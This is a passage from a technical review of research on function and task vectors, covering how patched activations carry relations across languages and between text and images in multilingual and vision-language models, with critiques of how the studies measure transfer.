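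The patching results of Opiełka and colleagues suggest that relations carry over between French and English. But these languages share an alphabet and many word pieces, so tests between languages with different scripts are more informative.

### Facts moved from English into other scripts

Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, used unfinished statements of fact in English and ten other languages. They copied the hidden state at the last token of an English statement and overwrote the state at the same layer in another statement. This is close to Hendel's method, except that the vector comes from a plain statement with its subject still in it, and there are no demonstrations. They combined the statements in three ways:

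- **Different relation and subject, same language.** They inserted the state from "The capital of France is" into "The language spoken in Germany is". In the middle layers, this tends to give "Berlin", which combines the relation of one statement with the subject of the other.
- **Different language and subject, same relation.** They inserted the state from "France's capital is" into "La capital de Alemania es". At somewhat later layers, the answer is often the English "Berlin" instead of the Spanish "Berlín".
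- **Different language and relation, same subject.** They inserted the state from "France's capital is" into "El idioma oficial de Francia es", which asks for the official language of France. In the middle layers, the answer is often "París", in Spanish.

The last result shows that an English prompt can supply the relation for a Spanish one, even when the Spanish words specify a different relation. Because both statements are about France, this result alone could also mean that the copied state already held the answer in some language-neutral form. The other two combinations make that unlikely. In the first, the answer depends on the subject of the target statement. In the second, a language-neutral answer would have come out as "París", which rarely happened.

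Fierro and colleagues infer that the last token receives the relation first, then the output language, and finally the answer. A vector from the middle layers can therefore hold "capital of" without "in English". When an English statement and a statement in another language had the same relation, inserting the English state into the other statement in those layers hardly lowered the probability of the correct answer, and raised it for some languages.

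This pattern appeared in XGLM and EuroLLM, two multilingual models with 7.5 and 9 billion parameters. The researchers kept only facts that a model got right and dropped languages with too few of them. That still left Russian, Ukrainian and Arabic for both models, and Korean for EuroLLM. In mT5, which reads the prompt with one network and writes the answer with another, the relation and the language arrived at about the same layers, and the researchers could not separate them. The inserted state always came from English, so the experiment doesn't show that an Arabic prompt could supply a relation to an English one.

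### Emotion labels in three scripts

*Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (Xue, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer in every direction among English, German, Spanish, Chinese and Russian. The model's task was to name the emotions in a sentence. The researchers used an unrelated task, picking an item from a list, to choose 20 attention heads. They averaged these heads' outputs over emotion prompts in one language, then added the resulting vector to zero-shot prompts in another.

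In the harder version of the test, the prompt lists colours and nations among the possible labels, and without a vector the model mostly fails to name an emotion at all. These are scores for Qwen3-8B on a scale of 0 to 100 (macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and gives every emotion equal weight):

| Source of the vector | English sentences | Chinese sentences | Russian sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
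| No vector | 0.6 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| English | 48.6 | 41.4 | 58.9 |
| Chinese | 46.3 | 42.2 | 58.8 |
| Russian | 49.4 | 42.7 | 64.6 |

The source language makes little difference. Russian vectors do slightly better on English and Chinese sentences than those languages' own vectors, but the difference is no larger than the variation between runs. Vectors from different languages are also very similar, with cosine similarities of 0.94 to 0.96 in Qwen.

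This is weaker evidence about relations than it looks. The task has only six possible answers ("joy", "sadness", "fear", "anger", "surprise" and "disgust"), and the published examples give them in English. If the prompts in other languages use the same English labels, a vector that makes these six words more likely would help in every language, and the model could choose among them by reading the sentence. In one example the model answered "yellow" without the vector and "fear" with it, which a preference for emotion words would also produce. Testing a vector from prompts with shuffled emotion labels would show how much of the gain comes from the vocabulary alone.

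### One translation vector, ten target languages

Translation vectors have had the most thorough test. Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, extracted function vectors from English-to-French, English-to-German and English-to-Spanish word pairs in three small models: Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Tiny Aya. They selected heads by patching, as Todd and colleagues had done, and corrupted the prompts by shuffling the translations among the demonstrations. They scaled each vector to the size of the hidden state it joined:

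$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha\,\lVert h_\ell \rVert\, \frac{v_t}{\lVert v_t \rVert}$$

Hidden states get longer from layer to layer, so adding a vector of fixed length would have a strong effect in early layers and a weak one in late layers. This formula keeps the added vector's length at a constant fraction of the hidden state's length.

The test used 120 other English words in zero-shot prompts that name no target language. For each word, the researchers looked up the first token of its translation into Spanish, French, German, Italian, Portuguese, Russian, Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Hindi. They ranked all tokens in the model's vocabulary by probability and recorded how far the translation moved up:

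$$\Delta\text{rank}(w) = \text{rank}_{\text{without vector}}(w) - \text{rank}_{\text{with vector}}(w)$$

On average, the correct translation moved up in all ten languages, although each vector came from only one language pair. The gains were largest in a similar band of middle layers for every language and vector.

The researchers also listed the tokens that gained the most probability. For "password" in Llama, the Spanish "contraseña" gained 21 percentage points, while words in Chinese, Japanese and Czech gained about half a point each. In Gemma the largest gain, 11 points, went to the Italian "parola", although no vector came from Italian. ("Parola" means "word" and translates "password" only as part of a longer phrase.)

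### What a better rank shows

A model produces one token at a time, usually the most probable one or something close to it. As Laiyk and colleagues acknowledge, the model will still practically never produce a word that rises from 10,000th to 5,000th place. Their results therefore show that a French vector makes Hindi translations more probable, but not that it makes the model translate into Hindi.

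There was a good reason to use ranks: the prompt names no language, so ten correct translations compete for first place, and accuracy can't be high for all of them at once. But the average change in rank favours languages that start far down the list, because a word that starts in 40th place can't gain more than 39 places. Suppose a French translation rises from 40th to 4th place and a Hindi one from 20,000th to 9,000th. The Hindi word gains 11,000 places and the French word only 36, even though the French word is now close to being the answer and the Hindi word is still far from it.

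Arabic, Hindi, Russian, Japanese and Chinese had the lowest ranks without a vector and gained the most, while the five European languages in Latin script started higher and gained less. Laiyk and colleagues plotted the absolute ranks alongside the changes for this reason, and they attribute the smaller gains to a lack of room for improvement. The larger gains for non-Latin scripts are therefore not evidence that the vector works better for them. The mean is also sensitive to single words. One translation that climbs 40,000 places adds 333 to the average over 120 words. The median rank, or the share of words whose translation reaches the top ten, would be easier to interpret.

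Scoring only the first token also makes the results harder to interpret, because models often split Hindi words into small pieces. The tokens that gained most for "shoes" in Tiny Aya include several single Hindi letters, and the lists for "program" and "restaurant" both include the Hindi word for "one". A vector that made Hindi text more likely in general would raise tokens like these, which would also raise the recorded rank of many Hindi translations. Comparing the correct translation with the Hindi translations of other test words would remove this effect. A general shift towards the target language can't explain all the examples, though, since "contraseña" specifically means "password".

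### Shared heads, ablation and whole sentences

Laiyk and colleagues attribute the transfer to shared attention heads. They compared the ten highest-scoring heads for each language pair and found that all pairs shared eight of them in Gemma, seven in Llama and six in Tiny Aya. Gemma-2-2B has 208 heads, so three random lists of ten would share only about 0.02 heads on average. But the overlap may not be specific to translation, since head scores in GPT-J looked fairly similar across quite different tasks. If the top ten heads for antonyms in Gemma also included seven or eight of those for French, the overlap would be weak evidence about transfer between languages.

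Removing the vector's direction is a more direct test. The researchers subtracted from the hidden state whatever part of it pointed along the vector, which in symbols is

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{v})\,\hat{v}, \qquad \hat{v} = \frac{v_t}{\lVert v_t \rVert}$$

The correct translations then fell in rank, again in languages other than the one the vector came from. Accuracy on general benchmarks mostly changed by no more than one or two points. The benchmarks included tests of science knowledge and common sense in English, and of general knowledge in German, Spanish and French.

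So the direction matters for translating and hardly at all for answering questions. But the benchmarks only test whether a model picks the right answer from a few options, including options in French, and never require it to write French. The direction could therefore still be a general signal for "answer in a foreign language", since removing such a signal could damage translation into every language without changing these scores.

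The first version of the paper has two further tests, which a shorter version leaves out. Vectors from the base versions of Gemma and Tiny Aya also improved ranks in the instruction-tuned versions. This fits the results of Davidson and colleagues, who moved vectors in the opposite direction, from post-trained models to base models, and succeeded with some pairs.

The other test used whole sentences. Laiyk and colleagues let the model translate into any language, then detected which language it had used and compared the output with a reference translation in that language. They used XCOMET, a neural network trained to judge translation quality, and BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with the reference. The XCOMET scores showed that the vector moved models towards valid translations, but less consistently than a written instruction did. BLEU scores were mostly low for every method, including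 the instruction. The shorter version of the paper lists whole-sentence translation as an open question, which seems the safer description.

### The word and the output language

If a translation vector can serve several languages, the model has to represent the word to be translated separately from the language of the answer. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, tested this in Llama 2 7B. They used one prompt that translates "book" from German to Italian and another that translates "lemon" from French to Chinese, each with five demonstrations. They copied the hidden state at the last token of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time, for 200 such pairs of prompts. The most probable answer depended on the layer:

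| Layer of the patch | Most probable answer | Taken from the German-to-Italian prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese | nothing |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian ("limone") | the output language |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian ("libro") | the output language and the word |

In layers 12 to 16, the copied state acts as a task vector for "into Italian". Although it came from German words, it makes the model translate a French word into Italian, even after five demonstrations of translation into Chinese. The vector therefore still works here when the input language changes. It also encodes the output language, since the answer would have stayed in Chinese if the state held only "translate".

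Next, they copied states from the last token of the word to be translated, where the model stores its meaning. This produced "book" in Chinese, so the word can change while the output language stays the same. Then they averaged the states for one word over five source prompts with five different input languages, including Chinese and Russian. If the state for a concept $C$ in language $i$ is a sum $z_C + z_i$ of a concept part and a language part, the average over $k$ prompts is

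$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(z_C + z_i\right) = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_i$$

and the concept part survives intact. If the two were inseparable, the average should be a muddle that the model can't use. In fact it raised the probability of the right Chinese word. Averaging over different prompts with the same pair of languages did not, so the benefit came from mixing languages and wasn't just a reduction in noise. The same improvement appeared in other models, among them Llama 2 70B and Aya 23 8B.

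Dumas and colleagues call these representations language-agnostic, but "shared" may be more accurate. Earlier decoding experiments by some of the same researchers found that the middle layers often decode to English words before the output language appears. If every language passes through a form close to English, averaging these representations would work just as well.

The results of Dumas and colleagues and of Fierro and colleagues are consistent with one order, in which the task comes first, then the output language, then the content of the answer. Dumas and colleagues find that the language comes before the concept, while Fierro and colleagues find that the relation comes before the language. Both papers note that these findings seem to conflict, but a concept such as "book" is the content of the answer, whereas a relation such as "capital of" is the task. The experiment of Dumas and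 colleagues can't show when the task arrives, because both of its prompts are translations and so the task never changes.

### Separate heads for language and meaning

Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, divide translation into two parts: writing in the right language and preserving the source's meaning. To find the attention heads behind each part, they corrupted prompts in two ways. In the first, the demonstrations are correct translations, but into a mixture of languages, so nothing in the prompt fixes the target language. In the second, every answer is in the right language but is a random sentence unrelated to its source. They then scored every head by patching, much as Todd and colleagues did, but with the log-probability of the correct token. Heads that repair the first corruption are called language heads. Those that repair the second are called translation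 heads, and the vectors made from their outputs are called equivalence vectors.

The experiments translated whole sentences in 20 directions, between English and ten other languages, with models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. In Gemma-3-12B, the top 5% of attention heads for language and the top 5% for translation are mostly different. The two groups have a Jaccard index of 0.13 (shared heads divided by all heads in either group), so about 23% of each group is also in the other, compared with 5% expected by chance.

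Adding vectors from about 1% of the heads on each list let the model translate as well as it did with a written instruction, though the prompt contained only the sentence. Adding vectors from just one list gave much worse translations. With the outputs of 1% of the language heads set to zero, the model switched between several languages within a sentence when translating out of English. Without the translation heads, it often repeated the source sentence or translated it badly.

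The researchers then combined a language vector from one translation direction with an equivalence vector from another. Translation quality stayed about the same whichever direction the equivalence vector came from, except for low-resource languages such as Wolof, in which the model has little ability. Cosine similarities fit this result. The output of the top translation head had a similarity of 0.7 to 0.9 between most directions. For the top language head, similarity was high when two directions shared a target language and otherwise mostly fell to the level of unrelated text, with exceptions such as Portuguese and Spanish, and Japanese and Chinese. The language vector for French decoded to the tokens "French" and "Québec", and the one for Swahili to "Tanzania" and "Kenya".

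This helps to explain why the vectors of Laiyk and colleagues work for many languages. They corrupted an English-to-French prompt by shuffling the French words among the demonstrations. All the answers were still French, so a head that only signals "French" would restore little and get a low score. Heads that restore the match in meaning score high, and Lasnier and colleagues find that this part is common to all translation directions. This selection may also explain the weak results on sentences, because a vector with little information about the target language resembles the condition in which Lasnier and colleagues added only equivalence vectors. Differences in model size and in the number of layers where the vectors were added could also be responsible.

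### Why an antonym vector brings French with it

The method of scoring heads can't explain the contrast with antonyms, because Opiełka and colleagues scored heads in the same general way. Their corrupted French prompts also kept French answers, yet the antonym vector from those prompts favoured French opposites.

The more likely cause is that a function vector sums the whole average output of its heads, so when all the answers in the demonstrations are French, it probably retains some trace of French. The same should hold for translation vectors, and there is evidence that it does. With an English-to-French vector, GPT-J completed "The word 'daily' means" with "tous les jours". *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* reports that single vectors reached an accuracy of 0.84 for English to French, 0.78 for Italian and 0.88 for Spanish, each tested on its own language. If a vector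 held only "translate", its answers would have been spread over many languages. The vectors in that paper replace a hidden state, however, so they may carry more of the language than a sum of selected heads does.

The two findings can therefore both be true of vectors with the same structure, namely a relation part and a weaker language part. The difference lies mostly in how the researchers measured success. In the following invented example, a higher score means a more probable token. A translation vector is added after "wallet", and an antonym vector from French prompts is added after "salty":

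| Candidate answer | Score before | Relation part | French part | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "wallet" in French | 4.0 | +4 | +1 | 9.0 |
| "wallet" in Spanish | 3.5 | +4 | 0 | 7.5 |
| "wallet" in Hindi | −2.0 | +4 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Opposite of "salty" in English | 5.0 | +3 | 0 | 8.0 |
| Opposite of "salty" in French | 4.5 | +3 | +1 | 8.5 |

All three translations rise, so a rank-based measure would show transfer to Spanish and Hindi, even though the model would answer in French. Both opposites also rise, but the French one ends up ahead, so a measure that counts only the English answer would show a failure. The French part is equally large in both cases, but it affects the result only when the test accepts answers in a single language.

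The target prompts increase the difference between the two studies. Laiyk and colleagues used prompts with no foreign words. Opiełka and colleagues ended theirs with two translations into French, so a small effect from the vector could be enough to make a French antonym the model's top prediction.

If this account is right, the language each translation vector came from should gain more than comparable languages. Existing data could test this. Laiyk and colleagues average their main results over the three vectors, which hides any such advantage. The separate results would have to be compared on a measure that doesn't depend on the starting rank, such as the change in log-probability.

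### A general signal for foreign languages

A simpler reading is that both kinds of vector carry a signal for "some language other than English". After the word "wallet", a model that stays on the topic but avoids English will tend to produce translations of "wallet", so this signal alone could raise the correct word in ten languages. Likewise, an antonym vector from French prompts would favour foreign opposites, and the French words in the target prompt would determine the language. The best evidence for this reading comes from Opiełka and colleagues, who found that Spanish vectors raised French answers almost as much as French vectors did.

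Some of the token lists published by Laiyk and colleagues are evidence against a general push away from English as the full explanation. In Gemma, the tokens that gained most for "spoon" start with "spoon" itself and include "ladle", "teaspoon" and "fork". A push away from English would have lowered the scores of these words. The vector seems to favour the meaning of the query in any language, including English, which is closer to what Lasnier and colleagues call equivalence. Their equivalence vectors are also hard to describe as a foreign-language signal, since half of the translation directions they come from are into English. However, the token lists are a few selected examples, and Lasnier and colleagues studied different models, so this evidence doesn't rule out a general foreign-language signal as one of several components.

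The evidence on language vectors supports the same conclusion. In the top language head of Gemma-3-12B, the vectors for Arabic and French don't resemble each other, which suggests that a common "not English" signal doesn't make up a large part of each. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) reports a comparable result for performance. With a vector for the right language, the average score over 12 languages was 65.87. It was 63.59 with the vector of the most closely related language, 62.10 with that of the most distant one, and 62.43 with a random vector of the same length, so the most distant language's vector did no better than a random one. Compared with using no vector, the right language's vector raised the score by 4.9 points and a random vector raised it by 1.4. That is a reason to include random vectors in any test of transfer, especially one that counts small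 changes in rank.

The Spanish result remains unexplained because the target prompts contain French words. A Spanish vector might contain a general signal that the prompt turns into French, or it might contain only Spanish, which is related closely enough to French to help. Adding the Spanish antonym vector to English-only prompts would distinguish these explanations, since it should produce opposites in several languages if the signal is general and in Spanish if it is specific. Repeating the test with a vector from Arabic or Chinese prompts would remove the advantage of a related language.

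Two similar substitutions would show how much of the transfer in translation comes from such a signal. The first would run an antonym vector from French prompts through the rank test of Laiyk and colleagues. If that vector raises the rank of the Hindi word for "wallet" as much as a translation vector does, their result mostly reflects a general signal for foreign languages. The second would use a vector from French-to-English pairs, which should contain the match in meaning but no push away from English.

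## Transfer between text and images

Unlike a prompt in French or English, a picture of the Greek flag contains no words, so a task vector extracted from written pairs such as "Greece: Athens" could fail on it even if the vector encodes the relation "capital of". Researchers can test this in vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text.

### How an image enters the model

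In the usual design, an image encoder turns small patches of the picture into vectors, and an adapter converts these to the form the language model uses for words. The language model receives the converted vectors in one sequence with the text, so image tokens and word tokens pass through the same layers and attention heads. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) describes this design for three recent models.

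Models differ in when images enter their training. LLaVA-v1.5 and Idefics2 are late-fusion models, built by attaching an image encoder to a language model already trained on text (Vicuna and Mistral, respectively). Fuyu is an early-fusion model, trained on images and text together from the start, and it uses a linear map instead of an encoder. The distinction matters for transfer because a late-fusion model had already learned the relation "capital of" before it processed any images. If a text vector works on images only in late-fusion models, the reason may be that they inherited their task vectors from a text model.

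### Task vectors in image models

Work on images began with a model that processes only images. *Finding Visual Task Vectors* (Hojel, Bai and colleagues, 2024) studied MAE-VQGAN, whose prompt is a two-by-two grid with an example input, an example output, a query image and an empty quarter for the model to fill in. Nothing in this grid corresponds to the last arrow of a text prompt, so the researchers did not know where to look for the task vector. The model has 512 attention heads, which makes $2^{512}$ possible sets of heads.

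They averaged each head's outputs over many prompts for one task, then used a learning algorithm called REINFORCE to choose the positions at which to insert the averages. The algorithm tries random sets of positions, measures the results, and makes positions from successful sets more likely in the next round. With the selected averages inserted, the model no longer needed an example in its prompt. It scored 0.353 at separating objects from their background, compared with 0.338 with one example, and its error at brightening dark pictures fell from 0.685 to 0.458. Choosing positions one at a time by their causal effect, as Todd and colleagues do with heads, gave a score of 0.230 at separating objects from their background.

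These results don't mean that vectors work better than examples in general. The prompted model saw one example, while the inserted averages came from many prompts, and the algorithm had used images with known answers to choose where to insert them. The method also inserts many vectors throughout the network, so the results don't show that one vector can hold a visual task.

Huang, Mitra and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Task Vectors Enable Many-Shot Multimodal In-Context Learning*, applied a similar method to models that process images and text. They averaged head outputs over 100 prompts with four examples each, and used another 100 examples to select the heads. On questions that blind people asked about their own photographs, Qwen-VL scored 35.2% with no examples, 44.3% with eight examples and 45.6% with the inserted averages. With a function vector built by Todd's method, it scored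 36.4%.

The same study tested transfer between flower species. The prompt showed one picture that matched the query's species and one that did not. Vectors from 30% of the species raised accuracy on the remaining species from 55.0% to 78.1%, so they can't have been lists of species names. Huang and colleagues also reused heads selected on one set of image questions for another set, but recalculated the averages for the second set. That experiment shows that similar tasks can use the same heads, but it doesn't show that the vectors transfer.

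A single vector can also make these models perform worse. *Where and What Matters* (2025), which proposes inserting vectors at several selected heads, reports that Hendel's hidden-state vector lowered Qwen-VL's average score on five image benchmarks by 5.89 points. One possible reason is that such benchmarks often mix many kinds of question, so their examples don't share one relation that a vector could represent.

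### From written pairs to pictures

Luo, Darrell and Bar (*Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, 2025) moved task vectors between text and images. They copied the hidden state at the last token of one run and used it to replace the one in another, much as Hendel and colleagues had done. The vector came from five written demonstrations, such as "Greece" with the answer "Athens", in Todd's "Q:" and "A:" template. The target run contained only a picture, such as a flag, and no description of the task.

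They used one layer per model, chosen by average accuracy on 30 validation examples per task, and tested on another 100. An answer counted as correct if its first token matched the expected one. These are the results for Idefics2:

| Task | Most common answer | Text demonstrations in prompt | Image demonstrations in prompt | Vector from text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital (Greece → Athens) | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
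| Country to currency (Italy → Euro) | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Animal to Latin name (gray wolf → Canis lupus) | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Animal to its young (dolphin → calf) | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.62 |
| Food to colour (persimmon → orange) | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Food to flavour (strawberry → sweet) | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Average | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.51 |

The first column of numbers shows the accuracy of always giving the most common answer from the demonstrations. With no demonstrations and no vector, Idefics2 scored 0.01. LLaVA-v1.5 averaged 0.32 with the text vector and 0.18 with text demonstrations in the prompt. It can't learn from image demonstrations. Mantis-Fuyu, a version of the early-fusion model Fuyu trained to follow instructions, scored 0.31 with the text vector, 0.09 with text demonstrations and 0.18 with image demonstrations. Transfer from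 text to images therefore doesn't require a model that began as a text model.

Surprisingly, one vector can work better than the demonstrations it came from. According to Luo and colleagues, the prompted models often describe the picture or repeat the input instead of following the pattern. Replacing the hidden state at the last token forces the model to use the task information. It also removes whatever led the model to write a caption, which usually fails when only the first token is scored. Part of the gain may therefore come from a change in the form of the answer.

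But form can't explain all of it. The six tasks come in pairs, and the capital and currency tasks, for example, both use flags and ask for a short answer. A vector that only prevented captions would not make the model name a city in one task and a currency in the other. The vector must carry at least the kind of answer, but it may carry no more than that, since a preference for city names, combined with the flag, might be enough to produce "Athens". The evidence is weakest for flavours, where the score of 0.39 is only slightly above the 0.31 from always giving the most common answer. LLaVA did no better than that baseline on flavours or young animals.

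Luo and colleagues also report that text vectors beat image demonstrations by at least 8 points on average in the models that accept both. In Idefics2, this advantage depends on one task, the names of young animals. Without it, the text vector averages 0.48 and image demonstrations average 0.49. With 100 test queries, the standard error for one task is about 0.05, so small differences on the other tasks mean little. A text vector can evidently replace image demonstrations in this model, but it isn't generally better.

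### Vectors from the original language model

Late-fusion vision-language models are built from existing language models, so researchers can also test vectors from the original language model. Luo and colleagues extracted vectors from Vicuna and Mistral, which had only processed text, and inserted them into LLaVA and Idefics2 with a picture as the query. Average accuracy was 0.37 in LLaVA and 0.52 in Idefics2, slightly above the 0.32 and 0.51 for vectors from the vision-language models themselves.

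A task vector from Mistral can't contain anything learned from images, yet it makes Idefics2 name a country's capital from a picture of its flag. So Idefics2 must convert the flag into a representation that works with a task vector from text.

For the same text demonstrations, the vectors from the two models had a mean cosine similarity of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.89 for Idefics2. Mismatched pairs averaged 0.58, so only part of the similarity is specific to the task. The vectors are alike whatever the task because they are all complete hidden states at the same kind of token in the same template.

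A rough calculation can remove the common part. Suppose every vector has length 1 and is the sum of a common part $c$ and a task part at right angles to it, and that the task parts for different tasks are also at right angles to one another. Mismatched vectors then share only $c$, so $\lVert c \rVert^2 = 0.58$, and the task part has a squared length of 0.42. For two vectors $u$ and $v$ with task parts $t$ and $t'$,

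$$\cos(u, v) = 0.58 + 0.42\,\cos(t, t')$$

A total cosine of 0.95 corresponds to a cosine of 0.88 for the task parts alone, and 0.89 corresponds to 0.74. The task parts would still be similar, but further training on images seems to have changed them more in Idefics2 than the total cosine suggests. The accuracy results are better evidence that the vectors persisted through this training.

### From pictures to written queries

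A text vector that works on pictures shows that the model can apply a task from text to an image. To show that both modalities lead to the same representation, image demonstrations must also produce a vector that works on text. Luo and colleagues report all four combinations in an appendix:

| Source of the vector | Query | Idefics2 | Mantis-Fuyu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Text | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| Text | Image | 0.51 | 0.31 |
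| Image | Text | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Image | Image | 0.31 | 0.20 |

Text vectors do better than image vectors on both text and image queries, and both kinds of vector do better on text queries. Switching modality between vector and query hardly lowers performance in itself. In Idefics2, the two same-modality combinations average 0.48 and the two cross-modality combinations average 0.47. In Mantis-Fuyu, the averages are 0.27 and 0.28. If vectors were tied to the modality they came from, the same-modality average should be clearly higher in both models.

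Accuracy varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. In Idefics2, image vectors gave the right capital for 81% of written country names, compared with 97% for text vectors. For naming an animal's young, image vectors reached only 4% on written queries and 3% on pictures, while text vectors reached 54% and 62%. The image demonstrations apparently did not convey this task at all, so these results can't show whether the model represents it the same way for text and images.

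Luo and colleagues suggest that image demonstrations give weaker vectors because they require an extra step. To learn "country to currency" from flags, the model first has to recognise the countries. They expect images to give stronger vectors than text when recognition is harder from text, such as naming a company from the description "a rainbow-colored apple". Their examples with logos, cartoon characters and internet memes fit this expectation, but they are a few selected cases without accuracy figures.

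Image vectors also depend heavily on the template. When the researchers replaced "Q:" and "A:" with Idefics2's own conversation format, the average accuracy of image vectors on pictures fell from 0.31 to 0.22. For food colours it fell from 0.39 to 0.02, although for capitals it rose from 0.58 to 0.78. The accuracy of text vectors changed little on average (0.51 to 0.54). Changing the template can therefore reduce an image vector's accuracy more than switching from pictures to written queries.

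### Written instructions and conflicting tasks

A task vector taken from a written instruction, such as "The capital city of the country:", can also be applied to a picture. Instruction vectors in text models mostly came from selected attention heads, but here the researchers again copied a whole hidden state. In Idefics2, instruction vectors did about as well as vectors from five text demonstrations when scoring ignored capitalization. In a separate test of spelling errors, accuracy was 0.39 with correctly spelled instructions and 0.51 with demonstrations. Stricter scoring may explain the difference. Accuracy was still 0.35 after two swaps of neighbouring letters in the instruction.

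Luo and colleagues then averaged the two kinds of vector:

$$v = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(v_{\text{instruction}} + v_{\text{examples}}\right)$$

Averaging an instruction vector with a demonstration vector improved on the five-example vectors by 18%, which appears to mean percentage points, as elsewhere in the paper. The researchers suggest that the instruction defines the task more generally, while the demonstrations clarify the form of the answer. When Davidson and colleagues added the two kinds of vector in text models, some of the benefit came from the larger size of the intervention. That can't explain the gain here, because the average of two vectors is never longer than the longer one. But averaging can also cancel out accidental features of one set of demonstrations. Comparing the result with the average of two vectors from different demonstrations would show how much the instruction adds.

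The next experiment gave the model an image and a question or request, then inserted the vector of a conflicting instruction. GPT-4o judged whether the answer attempted the new task. The share of answers that attempted it rose from 10% to 36% for questions about the picture, from 15% to 42% for questions that need outside knowledge, from 15% to 59% for formatting instructions, and from 8% to 65% for creative requests such as inventing a book title. Putting the new instruction in the system prompt (the general instructions at the start of a conversation) made almost no difference, except for formatting, where it raised the share to 49%.

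These shares count every answer that attempted the new task, even if it was wrong or also did the original task. The vector still failed to redirect the model on most of the questions about the picture. In Hendel's text experiments, the model usually followed the inserted vector when the two tasks conflicted, although those tasks were much simpler.

### Three phases across the layers

Luo and colleagues decoded the hidden state at the last token after every layer of Idefics2 to see how text and image demonstrations lead to similar vectors. In the capital task, the hidden state went through the same three phases with both kinds of demonstration. In about the first half of the layers, it decoded to a token corresponding to the colon in the prompt. In the next 40%, it decoded to words describing the task, such as "headquarters" and "cities", and in the last 10%, to an answer such as "Rome".

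The boundaries between these phases are less certain than the percentages suggest. The researchers plotted the phases using the probabilities of only three tokens, one each for the colon, the task and the answer, rescaled to add up to 1. One token can therefore have a high rescaled probability at a layer even if the model gives all three a tiny probability. However, a separate count of the most probable token overall shows the same progression for capitals.

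At layer 18 of 32, the top decoded word was the same for text and image demonstrations in three of the six tasks ("headquarters", "currency" and "species"). The decoded words overlapped less in the other tasks. For flavours, text gave "flavor" and "taste", but images gave "yes", "none" and "anger". For young animals, text gave "pup" and "babies", while images gave "young", "species" and "teenager". Image vectors barely worked on young animals, and on flavours they were less accurate than always giving the most common answer, so decoding and accuracy mostly agree here. Together they suggest that text and images share a task representation for some of the six relations, but not all.

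The researchers also plotted the vectors with t-SNE, which tries to keep neighbouring vectors close together when it maps them to two dimensions. The task vectors grouped mostly by task, with the two food tasks overlapping, while the representations of the pictures and words in the demonstrations grouped by modality. This supports the claim that the two modalities converge at the last token. But t-SNE distorts distances, so the plot can't show how similar a task's text and image vectors are. It would be more informative to compare their cosine similarity with that of text and image vectors from different tasks.

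### Recognition followed by a relation from text

All six main tasks have a simple solution in two steps. The model recognises the object in the picture, then applies a relation that it learned from text:

$$\text{image of a flag} \;\rightarrow\; \text{Greece} \;\rightarrow\; \text{Athens}$$

The vector would only have to supply the second arrow. If so, accuracy on pictures should be roughly the accuracy on written names multiplied by the share of pictures the model recognises. Capitals and currencies both use flags, so they should give about the same share. In Idefics2 they do:

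$$\frac{0.61}{0.97} \approx 0.63, \qquad \frac{0.40}{0.61} \approx 0.66$$

The animal tasks fit less well, at 0.65 for Latin names and 1.15 for young animals. The model may only need to recognize an animal roughly to name its young, because many species share a word like "calf" or "pup". The estimate for flags is also too low to be the model's real limit, since the model got 71% of the capitals right with image demonstrations in the prompt. Still, the two-step account explains most of the results, including why vectors from a text-only model work.

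On this account, the vector is abstract in that it works whether the model recognises Greece from the word or from the flag. But this abstraction is limited, because the relation concerns facts about countries and animals, not anything the model has to find in the picture.

Three further tasks come closer to testing that. Luo and colleagues took common questions about images from a large dataset: what kind of food the picture shows, what colour a man's shirt is and what he is holding. Each demonstration paired a long written description of a picture with the answer, leaving out the question. A vector from these descriptions gave an average accuracy of 0.69 on pictures, compared with 0.63 for the same descriptions in the prompt and 0.52 for image demonstrations.

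General knowledge about shirts doesn't reveal the colour of the one in the picture, so the vector has to direct the model to the right part of the image. Accuracy was 0.56 for shirts and 0.59 for held objects. The results have no baseline for always giving the most common answer, which could score well on shirts because they usually come in few colours. The prompt with written descriptions did nearly as well as the vector, so the failure of text demonstrations in the main experiment doesn't extend to all tasks. Relations between objects, such as one being above another, would be a harder test. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) extracts function vectors for such relations.

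### Evidence from newer models

LLaVA-v1.5, Mantis-Fuyu and Idefics2 have 7 or 8 billion parameters and are now old. Nikankin and colleagues compared how newer models (Qwen2-VL, Pixtral and Gemma 3) handle the same task in text and in images. A prompt might list some objects or show them in a picture, then ask how many bananas there are. For each version of a task, they found the circuit, the smallest set of attention heads and neurons that reproduces at least 80% of the model's performance.

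The text and image circuits shared 18% of their components on average. Overlap was close to zero where the model processed the list or picture, 12% where it processed the question and 38% at the last token. Replacing one circuit's components for the question or the last token with the other's had little effect on performance, although most of those components differed. Replacing the components that process the list or picture reduced performance to the level of random components.

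This fits the idea that text and images need different processing at first and can then use the same kind of computation. But every prompt contained the question in words, so the experiment can't show whether image demonstrations produce the same task representation as text.

Image tokens also became similar to the corresponding text tokens only in later layers. When Nikankin and colleagues copied these later states back into earlier layers, accuracy on images rose by 4.6 points on average, closing about a third of the gap to text. They chose the layers that worked best, so some of the gain may come from that choice. The model may identify the flags in image demonstrations too late to work out what connects them with the answers, which would help explain why these demonstrations give poor task vectors.

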